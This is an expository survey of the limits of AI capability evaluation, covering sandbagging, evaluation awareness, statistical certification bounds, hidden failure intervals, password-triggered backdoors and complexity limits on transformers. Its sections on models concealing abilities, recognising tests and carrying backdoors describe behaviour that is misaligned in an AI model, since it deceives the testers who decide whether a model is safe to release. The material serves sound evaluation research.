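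Mahran describes each agent by the inputs it can't tell apart. For example, an examiner who reads numbers only to the first decimal place can't tell 2.31 from 2.34. A system that reads only whole numbers can't tell 2.3 from 2.4 and must give both the same reply. The examiner can see that they differ, so it catches the system once it has asked about both. But a system that reads three decimals can ignore the last two and reply exactly as a one-decimal reader would, so its replies don't reveal the extra precision.

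Mahran proves from this that tests can establish a minimum for a system's ability to tell inputs apart, but never a maximum. Asking the system more questions doesn't help, but using a more discerning examiner does. A group of examiners also helps if each notices differences that the others miss.

The theorems make the strong assumptions that the system knows how the examiner perceives things, can work out the matching reply, and carries no memory from one question to the next. The theorems also cover only the ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary for competence but far from sufficient. For example, a program that only copies its input back can tell all inputs apart.

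### Capability as success if the system tried

Block's table appears more capable than it is, but a tester who relies on test scores will underestimate a system that hides its precision. Underestimating is the more dangerous mistake when someone must decide whether a model is safe to release.

Block had already recognised that behaviour can understate ability. An intelligent machine might not act intelligently, he wrote, because its programmers had made it believe that doing so was against its interest. He therefore distinguished dispositions from capacities. A disposition is a list of statements of the form "if the input is i, the output is o". A capacity also specifies the system's internal state, as in "if the internal state is s and the input is i, the output is o". A paralysed person keeps the capacity to answer questions but lacks the disposition.

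Harding and Sharadin applied much the same idea to machine learning in 2024. On their account, a model is capable of a task if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". This matches ordinary usage, since we don't say a pianist has lost the ability to play when she refuses to perform. It also supplies a definition that evaluations may lack. *Position* (2025) argues that AI evaluations treat scores as measurements of capability without specifying what "capability" means for the benchmark being used.

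Some parts of the definition are easy to make precise. Carro and colleagues, drawing on Harding and Sharadin, ask testers to state exactly which version of a system they examined and with what settings, tools and budget. "Reliably" can mean a success rate above a stated threshold, although testers still have to decide whether a run in which the system cheated counts as a success. That choice also affects the time-horizon scales discussed later. "Tried" is much harder to make precise, because a tester can't observe it and Murty and colleagues' formalism, which represents a model only as a function from questions to answers, has no term for it.

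In practice, testers use elicitation to approximate what a system can do when it tries. The simplest mathematical version defines capability as the highest success rate over some set of prompts. A set that is too small may miss the prompt that works, but the set of all possible prompts includes some that contain the answers, so any system that can copy would count as capable of everything.

Taking the maximum over prompts can also inflate a score through luck. Suppose testers try 100 prompts on 20 yes-or-no questions, and the system guesses every time. If the guesses are independent, there is a 45% chance that at least one prompt scores 16 or more. Testers can correct for this by running the best prompt again on new questions, but they also need to limit how much information about the task a prompt may contain. Chollet's measure of priors would be a natural way to set that limit if it could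 be computed.

Fine-tuning the system on the task is a stronger form of elicitation. It can override a learned habit of refusing or answering badly, but it can also teach the ability that the testers meant to detect, so a result means little unless the number of examples and training steps is reported. In Mahran's framework, if the agent is the bare model, a prompt is another input, but fine-tuning changes the weights and so produces a different agent. A definition of "tried" would have to distinguish changes that reveal an existing ability from changes that create a new one, and there is no generally accepted criterion for this.

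### Models that recognise tests

In 2025 and 2026, AI companies and outside testers reported that leading models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, and that some mention this in their written reasoning. This ability, called evaluation awareness, makes it possible for a model to perform differently in tests. It doesn't show that any model does, and testers can't tell from scores alone.

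The definition of pseudorandomness can also limit how far a model's test score falls below its score in real use. Here the model and its grader together act as the observer, which must distinguish test questions from questions in real use. If no such observer can do so with an advantage above 0.05, a model that scores 60% in real use must score at least 55% on the test. A larger gap would contradict the assumption, because the grader's verdicts on the model's answers would then distinguish the two sets of questions too well. Testers can get closer to this condition by using real questions, but they can't verify it by asking the model whether it noticed a test, because a model that conceals its abilities can also conceal its ability to recognize tests.

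Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is better documented in models that people have set up to do it than in models that do it unprompted. Mahran cites van der Weij and colleagues (2025), who found that fine-tuning can make a model approximately reproduce the scores of a weaker one across a range of abilities. This shows that the method works, but it doesn't show that any commercial model uses it. Mahran proves that no examiner who relies on behaviour can detect an exact imitation of a weaker model, but an approximate one like this leaves errors that a sharper examiner may notice.

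Mahran also discusses findings that are more encouraging for testers. Elicitation has recovered abilities that researchers had deliberately locked, and adding random noise to a model's weights has exposed sandbagging. Noise normally makes a model worse, so a higher score suggests that something was holding the model back. Mahran predicts that the increase will be smaller for tasks that need more layers of processing, because the noise damages the ability along with the concealment. The method would then work worst on the most complex tasks, and it requires access to the weights.

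## What a finite number of tests can certify

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) proves theorems about how many questions an examiner has to ask. A few hundred questions drawn at random from a stated distribution are enough to certify any system's average performance on that distribution. Showing that a system never fails is much harder, because it generally requires testing a large share of all possible inputs.

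### The guarantee

In their theory, a task consists of a distribution over test items and a judge that turns the model's output into a result, such as pass or fail. Three-digit addition can be a single task, where the item is a random pair of numbers, or 810,000 tasks with one pair each. A capability is any quantity that depends only on the model's results across the whole task family, such as its failure rate on each task or the highest of those rates. Block's table of conversations therefore has the same capabilities as a person who would give the same replies, even though it produces them differently.

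An evaluation protocol is a rule for choosing items together with a rule for turning the results into an estimate. The tester may choose each item in light of earlier results. The protocol certifies the capability with error ε and confidence 1 − δ if, for every model in a stated class,

Pr(the estimate is within ε of the true capability) ≥ 1 − δ.

With ε and δ both at 0.05, the estimate must be within five percentage points of the true value at least 95% of the time. This guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, so a protocol that works on ordinary models but fails on one specially built model doesn't qualify.

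Wu and colleagues assume that the model stays fixed during the test and that the tester knows the whole task family. Both assumptions help the tester, so the impossibility results also apply to testers who know less, but the positive results depend on the assumptions being true.

### Random tests from one distribution

Suppose a model gets 10% of three-digit sums wrong. A randomly drawn sum then has a 10% chance of being one of them, whether the errors are scattered or all fall on sums ending in 7. Each random test is like a toss of the same biased coin, and the tester only has to estimate the bias. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent results strays from its expected value, it is enough to run

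n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

tests. For a margin of five points at 95% confidence, that is 738 tests, and for a margin of one point it is 18,445. The formula contains neither the size of the model nor the size of the task family, so 738 random tests are as informative about 20-digit sums as about three-digit ones. However, the tester has to choose a distribution, because there is no way to draw evenly from sums of every length, and the guarantee applies only to the distribution chosen.

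For scores near 0% or 100%, the exact Clopper–Pearson method gives narrower limits than Hoeffding's inequality. GPT-6 Astra answered 40 of 41 problems correctly on FrontierMath Tier 4, which by this method gives a 95% interval from about 87% to 99.9%. If Epoch had drawn the 41 problems at random from a larger pool, the interval would describe the share of that pool Astra can solve, but mathematicians wrote the problems individually, so there is no such pool.

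A special case of this method covers tests with no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester rules out every p for which this chance is below 5%, which leaves

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 300 passes in a row, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies the same calculation to software that flags AI-written text. To certify with the same confidence that the software wrongly flags fewer than one human-written document in 1,000, a tester needs to run it on 2,995 such documents with no false alarms.

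The 95% means that a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time if the failure rate were above the limit, not that this particular model has a 95% probability of being below it. The calculation also requires independent tests. Suppose a tester makes 3,000 questions by changing the names and numbers in 30 templates, and the model gets either every version of a template right or every version wrong. The tester then has only 30 independent results, so a clean run gives a limit of 9.5% instead of 0.1%. Testers who stop whenever the results look good need a different formula.

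Ruling out rare failures takes many tests. A system that answers a billion questions a day and fails on one in 100 million will fail ten times a day, but certifying a rate that low takes about 300 million tests without a failure. Rare failures are also hard to demonstrate. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson method to estimate how often language models produce harmful text. When sampling turns up no harmful output, the lower limit on the rate is zero, so the test can't distinguish a model that is occasionally harmful from one that never is.

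Estimating an average also requires a limit on how much a single result can count. Suppose an AI agent loses a million dollars in one run out of 100,000. This adds $10 to its average cost per run, but 1,000 test runs will miss it 99% of the time. For measures that compare a model's output with real data, *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (2026) proves that an average can be estimated if no single score can exceed some limit B. The number of samples needed grows with B²/ε², where ε is the allowed error. If scores have no limit, no number of samples is enough.

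### When the model has seen the questions

Random sampling works only if the questions are new to the model. Suppose the developer trained on the same 1,000 three-digit sums that the tester uses. One model may have learned to add, while another has memorised those 1,000 answers and gets every other sum wrong. Both score 100% on the test, but their true accuracies are 100% and about 0.1%. The tester sees the same score for both, so any estimate based on it will be off by at least 49 points for one of them.

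Talwar (2026) turned this argument into a general theorem in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*. When the developer may have seen the test items and the tester sees only the model's answers to them, accurate evaluation is possible only if a small number of inputs make up nearly all of the distribution.

Some real distributions are like that. In 4.2 billion words of Reddit text, 3.46 million of them distinct, the 1,000 most common words make up nearly three quarters of the total, and the 100,000 most common nearly 99%. A tester of text-to-speech software could therefore check the common words without worrying about what the developer had trained on. Talwar's other example is a transit agency's chatbot, which has to give the correct price of a monthly pass even if that question appears many times in its training data.

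These tests still need more data. If k inputs make up most of the distribution, the tester needs on the order of k/ε² examples instead of 1/ε². A model trained on the sample can fail on exactly the inputs that are rarer in the sample than in real use, so the tester needs enough data to know how common each input is. If the tester can obtain new questions with answers, testing the model on a few hundred of them restores the ordinary guarantee.

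### Many environments at once

A company that wants to use one chatbot in nine hospitals needs to know the failure rate at each, since the chatbot could do badly at one hospital and still have a low overall failure rate. Wu and colleagues call each distribution of questions an environment, and ask how many tests it takes to estimate the failure rate in all m environments, each to within ε.

Testing each of the m environments separately takes about m times as many questions as testing one. Wu and colleagues prove that in general no protocol can do much better, because some families of environments require at least a constant times m/ε² tests. In their proof, each environment is a single distinct question, which the model fails with probability either ½ + 2ε or ½ − 2ε. Determining which probability applies takes on the order of 1/ε² tests, as it does to tell apart two slightly biased coins,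 and the results for one question give no information about the others. The same bound applies to finding only the highest failure rate, since any environment could be the worst.

Real environments usually overlap, and a tester can then use one answer several times. Suppose each hospital gets three quarters of its questions from a common pool and a quarter from a pool of its own. The tester draws half of the test questions from the common pool and 1/18 from each hospital's own pool. To estimate the failure rate at hospital 1, the tester reweights the results, multiplying each one by

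(probability of the question at hospital 1) / (probability of the question in the test).

A common question gets a weight of 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.5, a question from hospital 1's own pool gets 0.25 / (1/18) = 4.5, and questions from the other hospitals' pools get 0. With 1,800 questions, 900 are common and 100 come from each hospital's pool. If the chatbot fails on 45 common questions and on 20 of hospital 1's own, the estimate is

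(45 × 1.5 + 20 × 4.5) / 1,800 = 8.75%.

Hospital 1's true mixture also gives 8.75%, which is three quarters of 5% plus a quarter of 20%. The 900 common results count towards all nine estimates.

Reweighting makes the estimates noisier, because luck on a question with a weight of 4.5 counts 4.5 times. Statisticians measure the effect with the χ²-divergence between an environment p and the test distribution q:

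χ²(p‖q) = Σ q(z) × (p(z)/q(z) − 1)²,

where the sum runs over all questions z. Adding 1 to it gives the average squared weight. The χ²-radius V of a family is the largest divergence of any environment from q, when the tester has chosen q to make that largest divergence as small as possible. In the hospital example, the average squared weight is ½ × 1.5² + 1/18 × 4.5² = 2.25, and no other test distribution does better, so V is 1.25. If the hospitals had no questions in common, the best test would draw a ninth from each. Every weight would be 9 or 0, the average squared weight would be 9, and V would be 8.

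Wu and colleagues prove that

O((1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²)

tests are enough to estimate every failure rate. In the example, the overlap cuts the number of questions to about a quarter. Since a few large weights can distort an average, their protocol splits the results into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages.

How much the overlap reduces the number of tests depends on its form. If a quarter of each hospital's distribution is private, 1 + V is about 75 for 1,000 hospitals, far below 1,000 but still growing with the number of hospitals. If the hospitals instead draw on the same ten pools in different proportions, taking a tenth of the test from each pool keeps 1 + V at 10 or less, however many hospitals there are. The number of tests then grows only with log m. Wu and colleagues construct families with V of at most 1 that still require Ω(log m / ε²) tests, so the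 dependence on log m is unavoidable.

The method extends to infinitely many environments if every environment is close to one on a finite list. For example, each environment could be a coin with a different bias that produces strings of k tosses. There are infinitely many possible biases, but the number of tests needed grows roughly with √k.

Wu and colleagues also prove a lower bound for testers who draw all their questions independently from one distribution, and it matches the upper bound apart from the logarithm. The proof requires that no weight exceed c/ε times the largest average squared weight, where c is a small constant. The hospital example meets this condition with c = 1/8 and ε = 0.05, since the limit is 5.6 and the largest weight is 4.5. Wu and colleagues prove a similar result, with a similar condition, for testers who choose questions adaptively.

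Without the condition, the divergence can exaggerate the difficulty. Suppose 0.1% of one hospital's questions are of a type that comes up only once in a billion of the tester's draws. Those questions have a weight of a million, which raises the average squared weight to about 1,000. But the tester could ignore them and be off by at most 0.1 percentage points. Whether a modified measure would give matching bounds in every case is an open problem.

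The larger practical obstacle is that the tester needs to know the weights, and nobody knows the probability that a patient at a particular hospital will type a particular sentence. If questions are grouped into pools, the tester only has to estimate each pool's share from records, but any error in the shares carries over into the failure rates. The questions in a shared pool must also be equally likely at every hospital that uses it.

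### Failures hidden in an interval

All these guarantees allow a small failure rate, but some claims do not. "The model adds correctly" can mean that it never makes a mistake, as we would expect of a calculator. Testers can estimate any model's failure rate from O(1/ε²) samples, but *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows that for some classes of models they can't certify the stricter claim that answers stay correct when someone slightly alters the input.

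Wu and colleagues prove a stronger result for Boolean circuits. Take all inputs of n bits, and let f(x) be 1 if the model fails on input x and 0 if it doesn't. The tester may try T inputs and has to estimate the total number of failing inputs to within M. If

T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2^(n−2),

no protocol can do this with a success probability of 2/3 for every f that a small circuit can compute. The circuits need only be larger than a constant times n. The proof has five steps:

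1. Toss a coin. If it lands heads, the model never fails. If it lands tails, the model fails on a run of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs, starting at a random place, and nowhere else.
2. Take a tester who follows a fixed plan. As long as every test passes, the plan leads to the same T inputs whichever way the coin landed. Any one of them lies in the random interval with a probability of at most about (2M + 1)/2ⁿ.
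3. The probability that any of the T inputs lies in the interval is therefore at most about T × (2M + 1)/2ⁿ, which the condition keeps to a quarter. With a probability of at least three quarters, the tester sees nothing but passes even when the interval exists.
4. After a clean record the tester has to name a number. If it is M or less, it is off by more than M when the interval exists. If it is more than M, it is off by more than M when the model never fails. One of the two equally likely cases therefore goes wrong, so the tester fails with a probability of at least ¾ × ½ = 3/8, which is more than a third.
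5. A tester who makes random choices is a random mixture of testers with fixed plans. The average failure probability is still at least 3/8, so there is some f on which this tester fails more than a third of the time.

The failing inputs form an interval so that a small circuit can recognise them. To check that x is at least a, the circuit goes through the bits from lowest to highest, using one gate for each. For 40-bit inputs, two such comparisons, a NOT and an AND take 82 gates. Four more gates can flip the answer whenever x is in the interval. Adding these 86 gates to a correct circuit for a yes-or-no question therefore gives a circuit that is wrong only on that interval.

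With n = 40 there are about 1.1 trillion inputs. If the tester tries a million of them, the condition allows M up to 137,438, so the interval can contain 274,877 failing inputs. The tester will miss all of them three times out of four. Wu and colleagues state the theorem for sufficiently large n without saying how large, but the five steps can be checked directly for n = 40. To distinguish no failures from a single one, a tester needs more than 275 billion queries, a quarter of all inputs. At 1,000 queries a second, that takes almost nine years.

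Knowing that the circuit is small doesn't help the tester. The interval's two endpoints take only 80 bits to write down, and a million queries return a million bits, but nearly all of those bits would be the same whatever the interval.

### How much hidden failures matter

The theorem is compatible with the guarantees for averages. By the 3/n rule, a million random tests without a failure certify with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below three in a million, which allows about 3.3 million failing inputs out of 1.1 trillion. The 274,877 hidden failures are well below that limit. In this example, choosing questions more cleverly could improve on random sampling by a factor of 12 at most, and part of that gap comes from the difference between 95% confidence and the 2/3 in the theorem.

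If inputs arrive at random, a failure rate of one in four million is tolerable for many purposes. A model that answers a billion questions a day would make about 250 mistakes daily. The rate is much less reassuring if somebody knows which inputs cause the failures. A developer, or an intruder who tampered with the training, could build a model that behaves well except when a message contains a secret password, and the same counting argument applies to anyone testing that model. Wu and colleagues compare their theorem to results on how hard it is to detect such backdoors. An outsider who doesn't know the password and can only send messages has to search blindly, as the tester does.

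Ordinary mistakes are often easier to find, because they tend to follow features that a tester can guess and target, such as the length of the numbers or how many digits have to be carried. The theorem uses an interval at a random position, so the tester has nothing to guess from. It shows that black-box tests alone can't rule out such an interval, but it doesn't show how often trained models have one.

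### Structure that makes a few tests enough

Any language model in use has room for 86 extra gates, so a limit on a model's size can't rule out hidden failures. To rule them out, a tester needs to know how the model's answers on tested inputs relate to its answers on untested ones.

Parity functions, which report whether the number of ones in certain positions of the input is odd, have this kind of connection. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so if a model computes the wrong parity function, 20 random tests will miss the error only about once in a million times. On 40-bit inputs, the tester can instead try the 40 inputs that contain a single one and learn from the answers which positions the model counts. If the model computes some parity function, these 40 tests certify it on all 1.1 trillion inputs, whereas even a million tests could not certify a general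 circuit.

Parity is a linear rule. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) covers linear rules with d unknown coefficients over a finite number system, such as arithmetic on a clock with a prime number of hours. For these rules, any d independent examples determine every answer, and fewer than d cannot.

This method requires the tester to know already that the model computes a parity function. Talwar assumes structure only in the correct answers and allows any model. He uses self-correctors, a tool from program testing. To find the parity of an input x, the tester picks a random string r and runs the model on r and on x with its bits flipped wherever r has a one. If both answers are right, they add up to the parity of x (with 1 + 1 counted as 0). Each of the two inputs is random on its own, so if the model fails on 1% of inputs, both answers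 are right at least 98% of the time, whatever x is. Repeating this with new random strings and taking a majority vote makes errors as rare as we like.

Even if x lies in a hidden interval of 274,877 bad inputs, the chance that either question falls in it is about one in two million. The tester can therefore trust the model combined with the correction procedure on every input, but not the model alone, which still fails in the interval.

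Talwar uses self-correctors to estimate the failure rate of a model whose developer has seen the labelled examples. For parity functions on d bits, the tester needs a number of labelled examples roughly proportional to d and about as many fresh unlabelled inputs. The estimate can exceed the true failure rate by a constant factor. Talwar proves a similar result for functions that depend on only a few of the input bits.

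Most of what people want from a language model has no such algebra. For example, no formula links the correct summary of one document to the correct summaries of two random ones. Testers might instead look for a connection between a model's scores on different tasks. *Certifiable Evaluation*, by Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, assumes that each score is the dot product of a short list of numbers describing the model and an equally short list describing the task, plus noise. If the lists have five entries and testers have worked out the tasks' lists from earlier models, they can use a new model's scores on a handful of tasks to estimate its list and predict its scores on the rest.

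The method rests on an assumption about real models, and a model that fails in a new way would break it. Some systems solve research problems but misorder 9.11 and 9.9, which is a reason for caution. The method also predicts average scores, so it would miss an interval of rare failures.

If some structure rules out hidden intervals in real networks, it probably has to come from training. Ordinary training may seldom produce a network that is right everywhere except in an arbitrary interval, but Wu and colleagues have not proved this. They expect their impossibility result to extend to neural networks and transformers (the design behind current language models), and they leave open which properties of models and tasks would allow certification.

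If the task family is small, testers need no structure because they can try every input. *Small Enough to Know Everything* (2026) does this with transformers of about 12,000 parameters on tasks with around 100 possible inputs. If a model always gives the same answer to the same question, a tester can likewise run all 810,000 sums of two three-digit numbers through it and count exactly how many it gets right.

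### Rice's theorem

People sometimes cite Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can verify an AI system. Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s that no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever finishes. Suppose a checker could tell whether any program adds correctly. For any program P, one could write a new program that first runs P and then adds two numbers. The new program adds correctly exactly when P finishes, so the checker could decide whether any program finishes, which contradicts Turing's result.

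*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies this to AI systems that can run any program and concludes that no algorithm can decide in general whether such systems are aligned, meaning that they behave as people intend.

Rice's theorem doesn't settle the matter for a fixed network, however. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) points out that a network with a finite number of layers performs a fixed amount of computation on each input, so it always finishes. It also accepts only finitely many inputs, so the question is decidable in principle by testing them all. This is infeasible in practice, since there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. A system with tools and external memory is closer to the programs Rice's theorem covers, though any limit on the number of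 steps it may take makes the question decidable again.

Rice's theorem also rules out only methods that work for every program. People can still prove a particular program correct, and they can write programs with such a proof in mind. The 2024 paper proposes building AI systems this way, from components with proven properties.

The two impossibility results apply to different testers. Rice's checker can read the whole program and has no time limit, but it must handle every program. Wu and colleagues' tester can only query the program a limited number of times and observe its outputs. Their argument works for finite circuits, where Rice's doesn't.

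For a finite network whose weights the tester can read, the obstacle to certification is the amount of computation. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. As with subset sum, NP-completeness describes the hardest cases as networks grow, so a proof for one particular network may still be feasible.

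## Proofs that AI systems cannot do certain things

The theorem about hidden intervals limits what testers can find out, while other theorems limit the AI systems themselves. A proof that no system of a given kind can solve a certain problem would let testers rule out that capability without testing, and no better prompt could overturn the result. Researchers have tried to prove such limits from the design of language models, the amount of computation they do for each token, and the difficulty of learning from examples.

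### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer turns each input token into a list of numbers and sends the lists through a fixed number of layers. Each layer combines information across tokens through attention, a weighted sum over all tokens, and then uses a small network to transform each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model outputs one token. One run through the layers is called a forward pass, or a pass. Each layer processes all the tokens at the same time, so thousands of processors can share the work.

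Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a transformer that answers in one pass can only solve problems in a complexity class called TC⁰. The proof assumes that the numbers inside the transformer have O(log n) bits for an input of n tokens, and that its feedforward networks need little memory.

TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with polynomial size and constant depth. Each input length has its own circuit, and as the length grows, the circuit's size grows polynomially while its depth stays constant. A threshold gate takes any number of bits and checks whether at least k of them are ones, or at most k. AND, OR and NOT gates are special cases. Depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output, so it measures how many steps have to happen one after another.

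A chain of ordinary gates can compute whether a string has an odd number of ones, but its depth grows with the length of the string. Threshold gates can do this at depth three. For each odd number k, one gate checks for at least k ones and another for at most k. An AND gate combines the two to check for exactly k ones, and a final OR gate checks whether this holds for any odd k. For 1,000 bits, this takes 1,501 gates.

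A transformer fits into such circuits because each layer only does small calculations on a few numbers and adds up numbers across all the tokens. A shallow circuit can do the small calculations by storing the whole table of results. With 1,000 tokens, for example, log₂ n is about 10, and a calculation on two 10-bit numbers has only about a million possible inputs. Adding up numbers across tokens is a form of counting, which threshold gates do well. The number of layers is fixed, so the total depth is too. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) proves this separately for each component, from the first conversion of tokens into numbers to the final output.

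The TC⁰ bound depends on limited numerical precision. Earlier proofs that transformers can compute anything computable assumed infinitely precise numbers, and one such number can hold an entire input. Real models use 16 or 32 bits. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to far higher precision than anyone could use in practice, which suggests the bound doesn't depend on the exact number of bits.

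### A problem that seems to lie outside

Suppose a prompt describes n boxes in random order. Each box contains either a prize or a note naming the next box to open, and every trail ends at a prize. If we start at box 1, which prize do we reach?

A person can follow the trail while remembering only the current box, which takes about log₂ n bits. The puzzle is complete for L, the class of problems solvable with memory that grows only as the logarithm of the input length. If any problem in L lies outside TC⁰, this one does. Following the trail seems to require taking one step after another, and a constant-depth circuit allows only a fixed number of sequential steps.

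Merrill and Sabharwal list harder problems that log-precision transformers can't solve perfectly in one pass, such as solving systems of linear equations or deciding whether a conclusion follows from a set of if-then rules. These results assume that TC⁰ is smaller than P and, for some problems on the list, that TC⁰ is smaller than NP. Most theorists believe both assumptions, but nobody has proved either.

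The results concern exact solutions, though they often extend to approximate ones when theorists have proved that approximating the answer is also hard. They apply only to sufficiently long inputs. In the box puzzle, a transformer with suitable weights can double how far ahead it looks along the trail with each layer. In the first layer, the token for each box looks up the note in the box it points to, and so obtains the box two steps ahead. In the second layer, it looks up what that box's token found, and so obtains the box four steps ahead. Ten layers cover a trail of 1,024 boxes, and 20 layers cover about a million. A network with a fixed number of layers still fails, as the theorem implies, but only on extremely long trails.

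Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any design as easy to run in parallel as a transformer has similar limits, which is the trade-off in their paper's title. They add that these limits could be useful by steering training towards solutions that generalise, but they have no evidence for this.

### Writing down intermediate steps

The theorem does not apply to models that read their own output. Chatbots do this, because each token they produce becomes part of the input for the next pass. In chain of thought, a model uses this feedback to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

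For the box puzzle, the model can write the number of each box in turn until it reaches the prize. Each pass then needs only one look-up, so a small transformer can follow a trail of any length if its numbers have enough bits to identify each box. With more layers, the model can write less. A transformer that moves 1,024 boxes ahead in each pass can follow a trail of 10,000 boxes by writing ten tokens.

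Written steps also let a model solve the if-then rule problem, which is one of the hardest in P. The model finds a rule whose conditions it has already written down and writes the rule's conclusion. It repeats this until no rule adds anything new, which takes at most as many steps as there are possible conclusions.

How much the steps add depends on how their number grows with the input length n. If it grows only as log n, the model stays inside TC⁰. Suppose the model always picks the same next token for the same text and has a vocabulary of two tokens. With 1,000 input tokens, it writes about ten steps, so there are only 1,024 different texts it could write. For each one, a circuit can check whether the model would have written every token, given the tokens before it. Exactly one text passes, and the circuit outputs that text's answer. All the checks happen in parallel, so the circuit's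 depth doesn't grow with n.

With a realistic vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible texts is still polynomial in n, but ten steps allow 10⁵⁰ of them, and no circuit of that size could exist. A few written steps can therefore help a real model a great deal, even though they don't move it into a larger complexity class.

If the number of steps can grow polynomially, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. They can solve nothing outside P because polynomially many passes, each taking polynomial time, still take polynomial time in total. They can solve every problem in P by imitating a Turing machine, writing one token per step to record the symbol the machine wrote, its new state and the direction it moved. To work out the next step, the model can find the machine's position on the tape by counting the earlier moves, then look up what the machine last wrote there. Threshold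 gates can do both in constant depth. An algorithm that takes T steps on a Turing machine therefore takes about T tokens.

That number of steps is sufficient but often more than necessary, as the box puzzle shows. The only general minimum these arguments give is that a problem outside TC⁰ needs more than O(log n) steps. If P and NP differ, no polynomial number of steps is enough to solve every instance of subset sum.

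### A fixed budget for each token

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, start from the number of operations instead of the depth. They measured a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and found that it performs 109,243,372,873 arithmetic operations on any 17-token prompt, however difficult the question. It does the same amount of computation when their prompt asks for an explanation of renewable energy as when it asks for a number whose square equals four times its double minus twelve (2 and 6 both work).

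Sikka and Sikka calculate that a pass over a prompt of N tokens, each represented by d numbers, takes O(N² · d) operations, because attention compares every token with every other. Their theorem states that if a prompt contains a task of complexity O(n³) or higher, with n smaller than N, then a language model, or an agent built on one, will "unavoidably hallucinate". The proof uses the time hierarchy theorem of Hartmanis and Stearns (1965), which states that computers can solve more problems when they have substantially more time.

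Sikka and Sikka's first example is the task of listing every string of k tokens from a set of n tokens. With two tokens there are 2ᵏ strings, so the number doubles each time k increases by one, while the prompt barely gets longer. For a prompt of 30 tokens and d = 3,000, N² · d is 2.7 million, and the number of strings exceeds that at k = 22. They conclude that the model can't carry out the task.

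However, a model that lists strings has to output at least one token for each string, and it runs a new pass for every token, so its total computation grows with the list. The practical limit is the length of the output, since listing the strings for k = 20 takes about 21 million tokens. Sikka and Sikka also apply their conclusion to counting these strings, but the answer is 2ᵏ, which takes a few multiplications.

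The paper's second example is multiplying two n × n matrices (square tables of numbers), which takes n³ multiplications by the simplest method. A single pass has a large enough budget for this. A prompt that contains two 100 × 100 matrices has at least 20,000 tokens, so N² is at least 400 million before multiplying by d, while the task takes one million multiplications. In general, the prompt needs at least 2n² tokens, so N² is at least 4n⁴, which is always more than n³. The theorem expresses the task's computation in terms of n and the model's in terms of N, but a task can be cubic in n without being cubic in the length of the prompt.

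Part of the argument is correct. If a task really requires a trillion operations, a pass of 109 billion operations can't carry it out. The model might still output the right answer, from memory or by luck, but Sikka and Sikka count such answers as hallucinations too. By that definition, a tester who sees only the output can't tell whether a model has hallucinated.

### Checking the shortest route

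Sikka and Sikka also argue that one agent can't check the work of another, because checking is often harder than the task. Their example is the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. An agent that verifies by brute force that a route is the shortest has to compare it with every other route. For 20 cities there are 19!/2 routes, or about 6 × 10¹⁶.

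The example assumes that the verifier uses no shortcuts. Dynamic programming, which builds the best route from the best partial routes, takes about 20² × 2²⁰ steps, or roughly 420 million. The small Llama model performs far more operations than that on 17 tokens, yet nobody would expect it to find the best route in one pass. Its weights determine what those operations compute, and training did not set them to plan routes. Counting operations can therefore overestimate what a model can do, as here, or underestimate it, as with the matrices.

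Many other answers are easy to check. For subset sum, a verifier only needs to add up the chosen numbers. Showing that a route is the shortest probably takes exponential time in the number of cities, but this limits every verifier, including a person with a computer.

A model does more computation when it writes a longer output. At about 6.4 billion operations per token, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take 64 trillion operations. Sikka and Sikka doubt that this extra computation helps, for two reasons. First, they argue that each step is still limited to the same complexity. But a Turing machine does almost nothing in each step and can still compute anything computable, so a limit on single steps doesn't carry over to a long series of them. Second, they argue that the number of reasoning tokens is far too small for many complex tasks. This is correct for brute-force searches such as the one through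 6 × 10¹⁶ routes. They also cite experiments in which reasoning models failed on puzzles of increasing size. The next section covers this kind of test.

Tools increase the available computation even more. A model can write the dynamic programming method in a few hundred tokens and have a computer run its 420 million steps, and a second model can check the result with an independent program. Sikka and Sikka accept that several models together can do more than one model can, and that developers can combine models with more rigorous methods. Their theorem therefore covers a model with a short output and no tools, although they apply it to agents, which usually have tools.

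Other proofs that hallucination is inevitable use computability instead of running time. By Turing's result, a model that always gives a definite answer when asked whether a program ever finishes must sometimes be wrong. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that such errors, though unavoidable, can be extremely rare. One reason is that for any distribution of questions, there is some length that 99.9% of them don't exceed. Only finitely many questions are that short, so in principle a large enough model could store the right answers to all of them. It would then be wrong at most 0.1% of the time, even though it would still be wrong on infinitely many inputs.

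### Learning human behaviour from examples

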